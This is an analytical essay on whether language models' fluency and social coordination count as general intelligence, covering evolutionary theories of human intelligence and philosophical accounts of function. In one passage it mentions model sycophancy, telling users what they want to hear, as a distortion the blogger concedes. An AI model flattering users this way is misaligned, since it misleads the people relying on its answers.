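# Does fluency in language and social coordination count as general intelligence?

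## The claim and the arguments for it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine whose abilities are about as broad as a human's, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) means one far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work. People disagree about whether either exists yet. Most of the disagreement is about whether machines can do desk or laboratory work, such as proving theorems or replacing an accountant. A few writers instead point out that language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, already converse and deal with people about as well as people do, and they hold that human intelligence evolved for exactly this. If they are right, AGI already exists, and perhaps ASI does too.

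The blogger Steve Hargadon (2026) gives an unusually complete version of this argument in *Why I Believe We Have Already Achieved Artificial General Intelligence, Even Superintelligence*, posted on 23 June. He insists that the title is accurate, not exaggerated, "under a specific, carefully considered, and better definition of intelligence", and nearly all of his argument depends on that definition.

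### The terms

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict text. Developers usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Fluency is the ability to produce and follow language that is grammatical, relevant and suited to its context. Social coordination means making one's own actions and those of others fit together, through agreement, persuasion, convention or anticipation. Either can occur without the other, although Hargadon mostly treats them as one ability. Two drivers who meet on a narrow lane and each pull over to the correct side have coordinated without speaking. A lecturer can speak fluently for an hour without getting anyone to do anything.

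The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term AGI in 1997, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, and it caught on in the 2000s as a name for a system that could learn and act across many fields as flexibly as a human mind. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, later defined AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which emphasizes paid work rather than flexibility.

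The idea of ASI is older than either. In 1964 the statistician I. J. Good described a machine that would far outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, in a paper that the blogger jefftk (2026) revisits in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Superhuman skill at one activity falls well short of this. IBM makes the same distinction in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, and its own Deep Blue is an example, since it beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could do little else. In this usage, ASI lies some way beyond AGI. Tim Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, lists four pathways from AGI to ASI, including larger models and systems that improve themselves. For Hargadon, AGI and ASI arrive together because a single ability qualifies as both.

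### Hargadon's argument

The post is discursive, but its reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence is best defined by the function it served in human evolution.
2. That function was social coordination and strategy, carried on through language and shared narrative. It was not the discovery of truth.
3. Language models are extraordinarily good at this.
4. Therefore language models are generally intelligent, and even superintelligent.

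Premise 2 rests on a picture of the mind that Hargadon calls "separated". The oldest layer is the "adapted mind", a term he takes from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. It took shape in small bands of hunter-gatherers and makes people alert to status, alliances and the danger of exclusion. Over it lies a cultural layer of local stories and taboos that each child picks up. Conscious thought sits on top, like a rider on an elephant. It gives people little access to what drives their behavior, and they often explain that behavior after the fact. On this account, neither of the lower layers has the function of finding truth, and people reach truth when institutions such as peer review or the courts force them to face contrary evidence.

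Hargadon's case for premise 3 starts from the models' training text, most of which is the rider's work, the narratives that people tell one another. He considers a model trained on this text an external copy of the narrating part of the mind, one that produces fitting language faster than any person and on a wider range of subjects. He grants that models have distortions, including sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. This is less of a problem for him than it would be for most defenders of AGI. If intelligence never had truth as its purpose, then a model that produces a smooth story instead of an accurate one resembles its makers in that respect, and Hargadon prescribes outside challenge as the remedy for both.

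He says he is not claiming that current models have humanlike consciousness, autonomous agency, or the full range of abilities that people associate with intelligence in science fiction. He calls these open questions.

If all three premises are true, language models are intelligent in Hargadon's sense, but it doesn't follow that they are *generally* intelligent. His phrase "general or superior intelligence in that core domain" is awkward, because "general" ordinarily contrasts with skill in a single domain. Deep Blue was superior in its domain, chess, without being generally intelligent. To conclude that language models are AGI, the argument also needs the premise that social coordination is so broad or so central an ability that anything with it has general intelligence. This missing premise is the sufficiency claim, that fluency and social coordination are enough by themselves for general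 intelligence.

Premise 3 also has a gap. Hargadon's evidence for it is fluency, the speed and aptness of the text that models produce, but the function named in premise 2 is coordination. Testing for coordination requires observing whether the actions of several parties fit together, for instance by having models bargain or agree on a joint plan.

Hargadon's post states Premise 1 in a weaker and a stronger form. In one passage he writes that if we define intelligence by its evolutionary function, then current models qualify. Someone who rejects the definition can still accept that conditional. Elsewhere he presents the definition as what intelligence "actually is", and only this stronger version supports the claim in his title.

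Two other arguments reach a similar conclusion without the evolutionary premise. The first starts from the fact that people judge each other's intelligence largely by conversation, an idea that Hargadon also takes from Alan Turing's "imitation game" of 1950. The second holds that nothing could master language without also mastering reasoning and knowledge of the world.

### Definitions, tests and origin stories

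A definition describes what a thing is, a test gives a way to tell whether it is present, and an origin story explains why it exists. For example, a pear is ripe by definition when its flesh has become soft and sweet enough to eat. Shoppers test for ripeness by pressing the pear near the stem with a thumb. The origin story is that fruit became sweet because animals ate sweet fruit and carried off the seeds. The test can mislead, because an unripe pear may feel soft where it is bruised. The origin story doesn't settle what ripeness is either, since a seedless banana ripens without any seeds to spread.

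Turing's game is a test of intelligence, and premise 2 of Hargadon's argument is an account of why intelligence evolved. Premise 1 turns that account into a definition. It needs its own support, because Hargadon could be entirely right about why intelligence evolved even if intelligence is something broader.

The psychologist Edwin Boring took a similar shortcut from test to definition when he held that measurable intelligence is what intelligence tests test. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen (2026) credits Boring with a definition that researchers could use at once, but objects that it excludes infants and adults who cannot read, because they cannot take the test. Chen adds that a machine whose training text happens to resemble the test questions may outscore one that is better at everything else. Boring himself called his definition narrow and meant it to last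 only until further observation allowed researchers to extend it.

### What makes a redefinition a good one

Hargadon may still redefine the word. Scientists often redefine familiar words, and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed four standards for judging the results. He called the procedure explication, which means replacing a vague concept with a more exact one that suits a given purpose. In his view, an explication is more or less satisfactory, never simply correct or incorrect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap sets out the four standards, each a matter of degree.

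Carnap's first criterion is that a new concept should stay close to existing use. It should apply in most of the cases where people applied the old one, though Carnap allowed considerable differences where they bring a benefit. For example, people once counted whales as fish, and biology benefited when zoologists stopped doing so. Chen gives an example of a definition that strays too far, in which intelligence is the time a person needs to run 100 metres. This is clear and easy to apply but has nothing to do with intelligence. Hargadon's proposal is much closer to existing use, since people do call tact and persuasion intelligent. But they also call a solitary mathematician intelligent, even one who is hopeless in company, and a definition based on social coordination has to include her.

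Exactness, the second standard, requires rules of use clear enough to connect the concept to the rest of science. Carnap observed that scientific concepts have often progressed from sorting ("warm") to ranking ("warmer than") to measuring ("25 degrees"). Claims about AGI tend to stop early in this progression. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) finds that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three choices unstated: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. "Superhuman at social coordination" leaves the same choices unstated.

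The third criterion is fruitfulness: a good concept lets researchers state many general truths, as temperature does in physics. As a practical check on measures of intelligence, Chen adds that anyone who scores higher should also be likely to do better in similar situations outside the test. Whether Hargadon's definition meets this standard is an empirical question. If skill at coordination goes along with skill at many other things, the definition will be useful well beyond social life; otherwise, it will be informative only about social life.

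Simplicity is the last of the four and the least important. It decides between candidates that do about equally well on the others.

The standards conflict with one another. A General Theory of Intelligence's *Working Definition* page notes that an exact and simple definition often departs from the ordinary meaning of the word, while the everyday sense is usually too loose to build a theory on. Reasonable people can therefore apply the same standards and reach very different definitions. Pei Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) applies a version of these standards to the leading definitions in his field and settles on "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", which mentions neither language nor other people.

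Peter Strawson objected that to replace a concept is to "change the subject" rather than solve the original problem. Carnap replied that many such problems arise from vague wording and vanish once the wording improves. Both points apply to Hargadon's redefinition of AGI. Someone who asks whether AGI has arrived usually wants to know whether a machine can do the range of things that people can do, and may feel that a "yes" under a new definition answers a different question. Hargadon could fairly reply that the new concept explains more than the old one, but he would have to show that it does. He could also avoid the objection by using the new name he coins for what the models have, "Emergent Synthetic Intelligence", because an author can give a new term any meaning, while readers already have expectations about "AGI" and "superintelligence".

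Those expectations do change, which partly supports Hargadon. Scientific American reports the view that most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike. It also reports the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's argument that people redefine "real intelligence" each time a machine meets the old definition. Some resistance to the claim that AGI is here surely comes from this habit. But the history of the term counts against Hargadon. According to the same account, "AGI" caught on because it shifted attention from parlour-game imitation to competence across many fields, so breadth was central to its meaning from early on.

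### Two questions

Whether fluency and social skill are enough for general intelligence is a different question from whether current models are generally intelligent, because the models that talk so well also do a great deal else. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's Greg Brockman both said in September 2026 that AGI had come, but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. The results the society then collected for the model in question, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, have little to do with conversation. The model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the operation of a computer. The writer Robin Sloan, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), also thinks that AGI is here, because language models are general. They have gone beyond their original purpose,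 while earlier landmark systems such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, each had a single purpose.

Whether the sufficiency claim is true and whether GPT-6 Astra is generally intelligent are separate questions. If the claim is false, GPT-6 Astra may still be generally intelligent because of its abilities in mathematics, programming and other areas. Because it has those other abilities, showing that it is generally intelligent would not show that fluency and social skill are enough on their own. If the claim is true, someone still has to check that the models coordinate well.

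An imaginary system can isolate the sufficiency claim better than any real one. This system bargains, consoles and persuades better than any human being, but it cannot learn chess, find the bug in a short program or plan a week of meals. Anyone who accepts the sufficiency claim has to call it generally intelligent, so a person who hesitates to do so thinks general intelligence requires something else.

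In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) show how the two answers can differ. They argue that language is not enough for the highest human achievements, such as symphonies and scientific theories, which also require invention, complex inference, a body and self-awareness. But of these requirements, they find that chatbots lack only a body and, more tentatively, self-awareness.

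The answer to the second question also depends on the definition. Aguilera Briones used several families of definition to judge the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions that count task performance, but not under those based on human mental testing or the speed of learning. Under economic definitions it remained undecided, because evidence that machines had replaced workers was lacking. The evidence dated from 2024 and 2025, before GPT-6 Astra, so some of these verdicts may since have changed, though the definitions would still measure different things.

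## What human intelligence evolved for

Hargadon's second premise, that intelligence evolved for social coordination and not for finding truth, comes from a scientific idea about sixty years old. According to this idea, the hardest problem a monkey, ape or human faces is dealing with other members of its species, and primates became clever by doing so. There are strong competing explanations, and biologists still argue over the idea. Even if it is right, Hargadon's premise doesn't follow, because social life could have been the main force behind human intelligence without being the only one, and people might have needed true beliefs to succeed at it.

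### Humphrey's puzzle

In *The social function of intellect* (1976), the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey was puzzled that apes can reason impressively in the laboratory but seem to have no use for this ability in the wild, since natural selection tends to trim abilities an animal does not need. He spent two months watching gorillas in the Virunga mountains and thought they led the simplest life of any animal in the forest, with plenty of food, few predators and little to do but eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees do fish for termites with probes, but he believed they learned this by trial and error or by copying others, since nobody can work out in advance which probe will work best. He had yet to hear of a wild chimpanzee using its full powers of inference on a practical problem.

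Humphrey held that an animal shows intelligence when it "modifies his behaviour on the basis of valid inference from evidence". By "valid" he meant only that the inference is logically sound, which leaves open how the animal benefits. At the low end, an animal expects something because it has happened before in similar circumstances. Humphrey mainly wanted to know what the high end, which he called creative intellect, was for. There, an animal works out what must follow from a combination of events it has never met.

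Humphrey also warned against definitions that assume intelligence is useful. A. W. Heim had defined human intelligence as the ability to grasp the essentials of a situation and respond appropriately. Humphrey observed that replacing "appropriately" with "adaptively" would make intelligence useful by definition, so nobody could then ask what its biological function is.

His own answer was that "the chief role of creative intellect is to hold society together". Young apes need a long childhood and experienced elders to learn practical techniques, and a community provides both. But it also brings together animals of different ages and families who want the same food and mates. Each animal benefits from keeping the group intact but also from outmaneuvering the others in it. To do both, it has to think ahead like a chess player, predicting how others will respond to its actions and what it could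 do next in each case. Accumulated knowledge is not enough for this, because the evidence is ambiguous and keeps changing, partly because of the animal's own actions.

This contest escalates because an animal's rivals belong to its own breeding population. If quick wits bring more offspring, they spread, and the next generation faces cleverer rivals. Chimpanzees find it harder to outwit each other when the whole group is good at it, but fishing for termites gets no harder when every chimpanzee is good at that. Humphrey called this escalation a ratchet. He pointed out that an animal that socializes all morning has to be at least twice as productive in the afternoon, so he expected the ratchet to stop when social disputes took more time than the animals could spare from feeding themselves.

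Much of this supports Hargadon's argument, but some of it fits his premise badly. Humphrey argues that living in a group is worth the trouble because the group passes on practical knowledge, so social cleverness is useful only where that knowledge is useful. He thought human ancestors pulled ahead when they moved into the savanna, where technical knowledge brought growing benefits. The intellect he describes, a skill at predicting and outwitting others, is also older than language, and neither fluency nor shared narrative played any part in its origin.

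Humphrey admitted that the evidence was thin. If he was right, species with more complex societies should be more intelligent. But wolves, which have complex societies and less intelligence, and orangutans, which have simpler societies and more intelligence, looked like exceptions. Researchers also had no agreed way to measure either quality. He asked for a laboratory test of social skill, which should also test high-level intelligence. In a postscript, he credited a 1966 paper on lemurs by A. Jolly with anticipating several of his points.

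### Rival explanations

Later researchers developed Humphrey's idea in two directions. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten's 1988 collection *Machiavellian Intelligence* gave its name to the competitive version, in which intelligence evolved because it helped individuals manipulate others, resist manipulation and form alliances. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis concerns the demands of group life in general. It predicts that primate species living in larger groups should have larger brains, which researchers can test.

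Ecological explanations start with food instead. Fruit ripens in different places at different times, so an animal that lives on it benefits from remembering where and when. Other foods lie inside shells or under soil, and the animal has to get them out. A rich diet also supplies the energy that a large brain consumes.

A third group of researchers argues that human intelligence evolved mainly for learning from others. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) reasoned that if humans just had more general intelligence than apes, small children should beat apes at everything by about the same margin. If humans had instead evolved special skills for learning a culture, children should lead in social tasks before physical ones. They gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans.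 The physical tasks dealt with space, quantities and causes, and the social ones with copying, communication and other individuals' intentions. The table gives the share of correct responses overall and on four of the tasks.

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Working out from a noise where a reward is | 85% | 61% | 56% |
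| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching someone solve it | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Gesturing to obtain a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

The children matched the chimpanzees on physical tasks and did about twice as well on social ones. Tomasello and Moll (2010) add that correlating the scores revealed no general factor of intelligence. This is the best single piece of evidence that evolution gave humans a specifically social ability. But the children also did better on the causal tasks that didn't require handling tools, so Herrmann and colleagues allow that the human specialty may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. Humans also designed and ran the tests, which could have favored the children, although the researchers cite earlier studies in which apes did no better with partners of their own species.

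They also describe social skill as a "bootstrap" that children use to acquire language, then the working skills of the adults around them, and in many cultures writing and mathematics. They think a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few of the abilities that set humans apart. At two and a half, children already have the social skills but still lack most of the other abilities. So the experiment supports the view that humans acquire their other abilities through social skill, not that social skill already amounts to those abilities.

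Pinker's *The cognitive niche* (2010) presents the last rival account, which gives a role to both tools and social life. The title phrase comes from John Tooby and Irven DeVore, who used it for a way of life that depends on cooperation and on reasoning about cause and effect. Apart from fruit, nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism that has evolved defenses such as speed, armor or poison. These defenses can improve only over many generations, but people can invent a trap or a way to remove a poison within a lifetime. Pinker's example is an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters recognize an active burrow by the insects around its mouth, fill it with smoke, seal the other exits and listen at the ground for movement. On one hunt, after digging had failed several times, a man pushed a knotted vine down the hole and twirled it so that the others could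 hear where the tunnel led.

Hunting required knowledge of animals, some physics and geometry, and a team that could talk. Pinker argues that know-how, cooperation and language evolved together because each makes the other two more valuable. A person who teaches someone to fish still knows how to fish, so knowledge is a good thing to trade, which makes cooperation more rewarding. Cooperation in turn makes it worthwhile to speak, since nobody gains by informing an enemy. Whiten and Erdal, in *The human socio-cognitive niche and its evolutionary origins*, consider the emphasis on intelligence and technology "compelling, yet insufficient". They keep technology in the account but want more weight on egalitarian living, mindreading and culture.

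Pinker and Humphrey also differ over where abstract thought came from. Humphrey believed that essentially the same social intelligence later produced philosophy and science. Pinker traces scientific thinking largely to concepts of space and force, which people extend to other subjects. For example, people say that an inheritance "goes" to Fred just as a messenger goes to Istanbul, and in both cases a listener can infer that what moved is now at the destination and no longer where it started.

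According to the cognitive niche account, human intelligence evolved for reasoning about the physical world as well as for dealing with other people. Tooby contributed to this account, which is awkward for Hargadon, whose "adapted mind" is also partly Tooby's idea.

### A model of the growing brain

Most tests of these hypotheses look for correlations, but a correlation between brain size and group size could mean that large groups favor large brains or that large brains make large groups possible. In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, González-Forero and Gardner (2018) instead built a mathematical model of a population in which brains use energy and also help to obtain it. They looked for the conditions under which brains and bodies of human size would evolve.

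The model follows females from birth. At each age a female has a certain amount of energy, and she divides what is available for growth among brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. Every tissue she builds then needs energy for upkeep. The brain uses part of its energy to learn and remember skills, and the skills bring in more energy. A bigger brain can therefore make up for the energy it uses, but only if the extra skill brings in enough.

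How much it yields depends on the problems she faces. The model has four types:

- ecological ("me versus nature"), such as finding food alone, where only her own skill counts;
- cooperative ("us versus nature"), where she and a partner of the same age pool their skills;
- competition between individuals ("me versus you"), where her skill works against one opponent's;
- competition between groups ("us versus them"), where she and a partner face another pair.

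González-Forero and Gardner tested mixtures of the four kinds of challenge across the whole range. For each mixture, they let the pattern of growth evolve and compared the resulting adult brain and body with those of real women. The best match to *Homo sapiens* came from about 60% ecological challenges, 30% cooperative ones, 10% competition between groups and almost no competition between individuals.

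These figures are shares of the problems an individual faces, so they don't mean that social life accounts for 40% of the human brain. In the best-fitting scenario, social problems made brains smaller, because an individual who can rely on a partner's skill does better to put less energy into her own brain. Conflict between groups had a similar effect, probably because individuals can rely on a partner there too. Competition between individuals could enlarge the brain under some assumptions, but it left the body too small. When such competition was common, it could stop growth altogether, because developing skill was no longer worthwhile against large-brained opponents and the females put their energy into early reproduction.

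This last result bears on Humphrey's ratchet, and the anthropologist Richard McElreath explains the mechanism in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, a commentary published alongside the study. When one competitor becomes more skilled, the others can match her and the advantage disappears, whereas an ecological challenge does not get harder in response. A social arms race may be real and still fail to produce a large brain, given how much energy a large brain uses.

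The result doesn't explain why many other animals face ecological challenges without evolving human-sized brains. In the model, brains of that size evolved only if extra skill kept bringing good returns as a young individual learned more. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that teaching, language and a growing stock of shared skills may have kept these returns high. Culture would then explain why ecological problems had such an unusual effect in humans. McElreath notes that this is still speculation because the model does not include cultural learning.

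The modelers chose the 60-30-10 split of challenges to bring the predicted adult brain and body sizes close to the real ones. *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, a later paper by González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, lists 26 parameters in a newer version of the model, 13 of them estimated from data, and the split is not among those 13. The modelers could vary three proportions to match two adult measurements, so a close match is not very surprising. The model also produced a human timetable of childhood, adolescence and adulthood without being fitted to it, which is a better reason to take it seriously, although it did less well on brain size in the early years. McElreath adds that some results depend on details such as how skill turns into reproductive success.

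The model also greatly simplifies social life. Other people appear in it as one or three individuals of the same age, each with a certain amount of skill. They don't lie, remember favors, gossip or change sides. Skills serve only to obtain energy, so an ape would gain nothing from alliances that won him mates but no extra food. Humphrey argued that social problems are hard because the other player adapts during the game, which the model leaves out. The model is strong evidence against the idea that competition for food between individuals built the human brain, but weaker evidence against the richer social hypotheses.

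What made the brain larger may also differ from what shaped human intelligence. A brain that grew because of food might still have come to be used largely for dealing with other people. González-Forero and Gardner say that so large a share of cooperation could have shaped human thinking toward cooperation even if it did not enlarge the brain. In the newer version of the model, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles found no direct selection for brain size. Large brains evolved there as a by-product of selection for fertility, because the two develop together. If that is correct, it is a mistake to ask what the human brain's size evolved for, though we could still ask what particular abilities evolved for.

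### Evidence from other animals

Dunbar still argues that living in large groups selected for large brains in primates. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (Dunbar, 2026) reanalyzed 31 pairs of related primates. Primates can protect themselves from predators by growing larger or by living in larger groups. Dunbar found that unusually large brains went with living in larger groups, and that species could enlarge their brains substantially only if they also ate more fruit. He proposes that predators favor large groups, which in turn favor large brains because keeping such a group together is mentally demanding, and that fruit supplies the energy those brains need. Two studies had reported no correlation between brain size and group size, but Dunbar replies that they tested what limits brain size rather than what selects for it.

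The distinction is fair, because diet could limit brain size without being the reason larger brains evolved. Similarly, the size of families' houses might follow their income more closely than their number of children, even if some families move to larger houses because of children, since income limits what they can buy whatever their reason for buying it. But a diet of fruit may also demand a good memory for places and seasons, which would make it a reason for a larger brain as well as a means to one. And in Dunbar's own causal chain, the first cause is predation, an ecological problem that primates solve by social means.

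Other primate data also support both ecological and social explanations. In *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions*, Bouret, Paradis and colleagues (2024) measured brains from 16 primate species, including humans. Apart from body mass, the best predictors of brain size were the distance a species travels each day, which they used as a sign of how demanding its foraging is, and its population density, a rough sign of how much social contact it has. Travel distance was the more robust predictor. When the researchers left out one species at a time, it lost statistical significance once, and population density lost it four times. For the frontal pole, a region at the front of the brain that people use to think about their own and others' thoughts, the two influences were about equal. The researchers also point out that the social and ecological hypotheses both assume that whole-brain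 volume is a good proxy for intelligence.

A comparison within one species avoids some of these difficulties. Ma, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes*, studied two populations of a cichlid that shelters in empty shells in Lake Tanganyika. Each fish had about six neighbors within half a meter where shells were dense, but only about one, usually its mate, where they were sparse. Fish in the crowded population interacted nearly seven times as often, and for a fish of average size their brains were about 17% larger. The two populations fed at similar rates, so extra food is an unlikely explanation. But the study compared only two places. Fish brains also change readily with experience, so the crowded fish may have grown larger brains during their own lives, without any evolved difference.

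Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish have some of the largest brains of any invertebrates relative to their bodies, yet most live alone, die after breeding once and give their young little or no care, and many eat their own kind. Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, searched 3,933 papers for data on 79 species. Species that live on or near the sea floor, where food is richer and more varied, had larger brains than those of the open water, and the effect was about two thirds as strong as that of body size. Sociable species did not have larger brains. Their brains may have been slightly smaller, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

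Basava and colleagues show that an animal can have a large brain and flexible behavior without much of a social life, though they do not claim to have shown what caused cephalopod brains to grow. Their result is weaker evidence about humans, whose last common ancestor with the octopus lived more than 500 million years ago. They also review earlier work across the animal kingdom, which has mixed results. One meta-analysis found that more social animals tend to score higher on measures of cognition, both between and within species. Yet a large study of primates found that a diet of fruit predicted brain size better than group size did, and among reptiles the solitary species have the larger brains. Sociality seems to be one factor that can lead to a large brain, and its effect depends on the animal and on what its social life is like.

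### Truth and persuasion

The argumentative theory of reasoning comes closest to supporting Hargadon's denial that intelligence evolved to find truth. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber propose that people evolved the ability to reason so that they could persuade others with arguments and judge the arguments others make.

Mercier and Sperber point to decades of experiments in which people often fail simple logical problems posed in the abstract but do well when the same problems come up in an argument. People also look for reasons that favor what they already think. This confirmation bias hinders someone trying to find the truth but helps someone trying to win an argument. Skilled arguers, they write, are "not after the truth but after arguments supporting their views". Hargadon's rider, who explains behavior after the fact, is similar.

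But the theory also covers listeners, who need the truth. Communication lasts only while both sides benefit. If speakers could mislead at will, listeners would stop paying attention and speaking would be pointless. Listeners therefore protect themselves by considering whether a speaker is competent and well disposed, and by checking what they hear against what they already believe. A speaker they do not fully trust can instead start from things they accept and show that the conclusion follows. Mercier and Sperber argue that this exchange makes communication more reliable on the whole, and that this is why the ability to reason was worth having.

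Suppose two hunters disagree about which way a herd has gone. Each defends his first guess and ignores the evidence against it. The others listen to both and follow the one who can point to fresh tracks. Both hunters are biased, but their disagreement makes the group more likely to eat because the listeners can tell a better argument from a worse one. If they could not, natural selection would have been unlikely to favor arguing.

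Hargadon expects outside challenge to come from courts and peer review. In Mercier and Sperber's account, it also occurs on a small scale between any speaker and a doubtful listener, and they consider it part of what evolved. If they are right, courts use an old human ability rather than make up for a missing one.

Their theory also covers less of the mind than Hargadon needs. They define reasoning as consciously accepting a conclusion because of the reasons for it. They distinguish it from inference, which goes on mostly without awareness whenever a person sees an object, reaches for a cup or expects rain. They say inference serves to augment and correct the information a creature has. That is a truth-seeking function, and inference makes up a far larger part of intelligence than arguing does. Jonathan Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, replied that even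 if reasoning evolved mainly for argument, humans have since used it for reflective thinking and for weighing the consequences of decisions.

Humphrey's work offers some support to both sides. He thought that minds suited to social life make characteristic mistakes elsewhere because they treat facts as open to persuasion. People bargain with the weather through prayer and sacrifice. A gambler who has lost repeatedly on red keeps betting on it, as though persistence could persuade the wheel. On the other hand, an animal that misjudges who will take its side in a fight is likely to lose. Even a pure convention requires some accuracy. A country can drive on either side of the road, but each driver needs to be right about which side the others will use. Social life does sometimes reward false beliefs, such as a flattering story about one's own group, and that part of Hargadon's claim is correct.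 But people who share such a story still need many true beliefs about one another to live together.

### How much of the premise is left

The evidence supports a weaker premise than the one Hargadon uses. Living with others was very probably one of the main pressures on human intelligence, and humans have social abilities from early childhood that other apes lack. But nobody has shown that social life was the only pressure or even the largest, and the one attempt to quantify the pressures on humans attributed the largest share to ecological problems. The claim that truth did not matter has the least support, since both Humphrey's contest of wits and Mercier and Sperber's account of argument depend on somebody reaching correct conclusions.

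The weaker premise would also change what Hargadon's method requires of a machine. If intelligence is whatever human intelligence evolved to do, and that included finding food, making tools and working out hidden causes, then a language model has to be judged on those abilities too.

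## Whether an evolved function can define intelligence

Even if human intelligence did evolve for social coordination, as Hargadon claims, he still needs his first premise, that the function intelligence served in evolution determines what intelligence is. Philosophers of biology have two main accounts of function. In the selected-effects account, a thing's function depends on its history, and in the causal-role account, it depends on what the thing does now. Hargadon needs evolutionary history to arrive at his definition, but to apply it to a machine he has to rely on what the machine does now.

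### Two accounts of function

Hearts reliably pump blood and make a thumping noise. A theory of function has to explain why only the pumping is their function.

The selected-effects account explains a thing's function by its history. Pumping blood is the heart's function because it helped our ancestors survive, which is why hearts exist today. The noise hearts make helped nobody survive, so it is not their function. The philosopher Larry Wright defended this idea in 1973 and later put it into a formula, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* quotes: the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there, and X is there because it does Z.

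Wright wanted the formula to cover tools as well as organs, but it covers too much. If a man grips a live electric pole, the current runs through him and stops him from letting go. His grip lets the current through and the current keeps him gripping, so by the formula, the function of his grip is to let electricity through. Karen Neander's 1991 definition avoids such cases by requiring natural selection. An organ's function is whatever organs of that type did that helped the organism's ancestors and their relatives reproduce, and so caused natural selection to favor the genes for that organ.

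*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) defends a broader historical account that also covers words, customs and tools. Roughly, a thing has a "proper function" if it is a copy of earlier things that did something useful and it exists because they did so. A thing can also derive a function from whatever produced it.

The historical account is good at explaining why a trait exists, and *The strangeness of functions* notes that biologists often want such an explanation when they assign a function. The account also explains malfunction. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, which is why we say something is wrong with it. Millikan makes the same point about a can opener that won't open a can no matter how hard anyone forces it.

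*Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) argues that philosophers had misunderstood what scientists use functions for. According to Cummins, scientists cite the heart's function to explain how blood circulates, not why there are hearts. He compares this to an assembly line, which can build a product because each worker or machine can do a simpler task and the tasks happen in a certain order. A worker can do many things, but his function on the line is the one that helps explain how the line makes the product. If the line also makes a second product, he may have a different function in making that one.

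On this account, a thing's function does not depend on its history. Cummins imagines a stone fragment that fell onto a mosaic when an ancient building collapsed, and that local people have used as a sundial for centuries. Its function is to show the time, though nobody put it there for that. But a part must be able to do its job, so a heart that cannot pump no longer has pumping as its function. Some defenders reply that biology does not need a notion of malfunction, and others that malfunction is just working in a statistically unusual way.

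The two accounts answer different questions, and biologists can use both. Millikan accepts Cummins's account as an illuminating one of what it is to *function as* something, as when a rock functions as a paperweight. But when Hargadon defines intelligence by "the function it actually served in our evolutionary history", he means a selected effect.

### Feathers, reading and Swampman

Feathers may first have kept small dinosaurs warm and only later helped their descendants fly. In 1982 the paleontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the word "exaptation" for a feature that now has a use it did not originally evolve for. If a trait's first use defined it, a feather would be a kind of insulation, and its role in flight would be incidental.

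Defenders of selected effects can answer that recent selection determines a trait's function. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to handle cases like penguin flippers. These no longer have the function of flight, although selection once shaped the forelimbs of penguins' ancestors for flying. Feathers do have that function in birds that fly, since selection has long maintained them for it. On this view, the function of intelligence depends less on what first made our ancestors clever than on what has kept their descendants clever since, which may include farming, building and trade as well as alliances.

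Reading and mathematics are harder cases. Writing is only a little over five thousand years old, and for most of that time few people could read, so natural selection can hardly have produced an ability for it. Cosmides and Tooby, the psychologists from whom Hargadon takes the "adapted mind", offer an explanation of where such abilities come from in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence* (2002). They argue that a mind that improvises has to pursue intermediate goals that have no value in themselves. Their example is Zorro, who plays the fool to hide his identity so that he can defeat his enemies. As a by-product, a mind that evolved to do this can also pursue many goals that bring no biological advantage. These could include learning to read or solving an equation for its own sake.

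A strict selected-effects definition excludes by-products such as mathematics from intelligence, just as it excludes thumping from the function of the heart. This is hard to accept, since mathematics is one of the first examples of intelligence that people give.

We can bring reading and mathematics back in by treating learning as a kind of selection, as the philosophers David Papineau and Fred Dretske did. A child tries out responses and keeps the ones that work, so a learned ability could have a function of its own. Roloff argues in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that Millikan's theory already covers traits that appear within a single lifetime. The function of reading would then be to get meaning from text. But this function comes from schooling, not from evolution, and it isn't social coordination.

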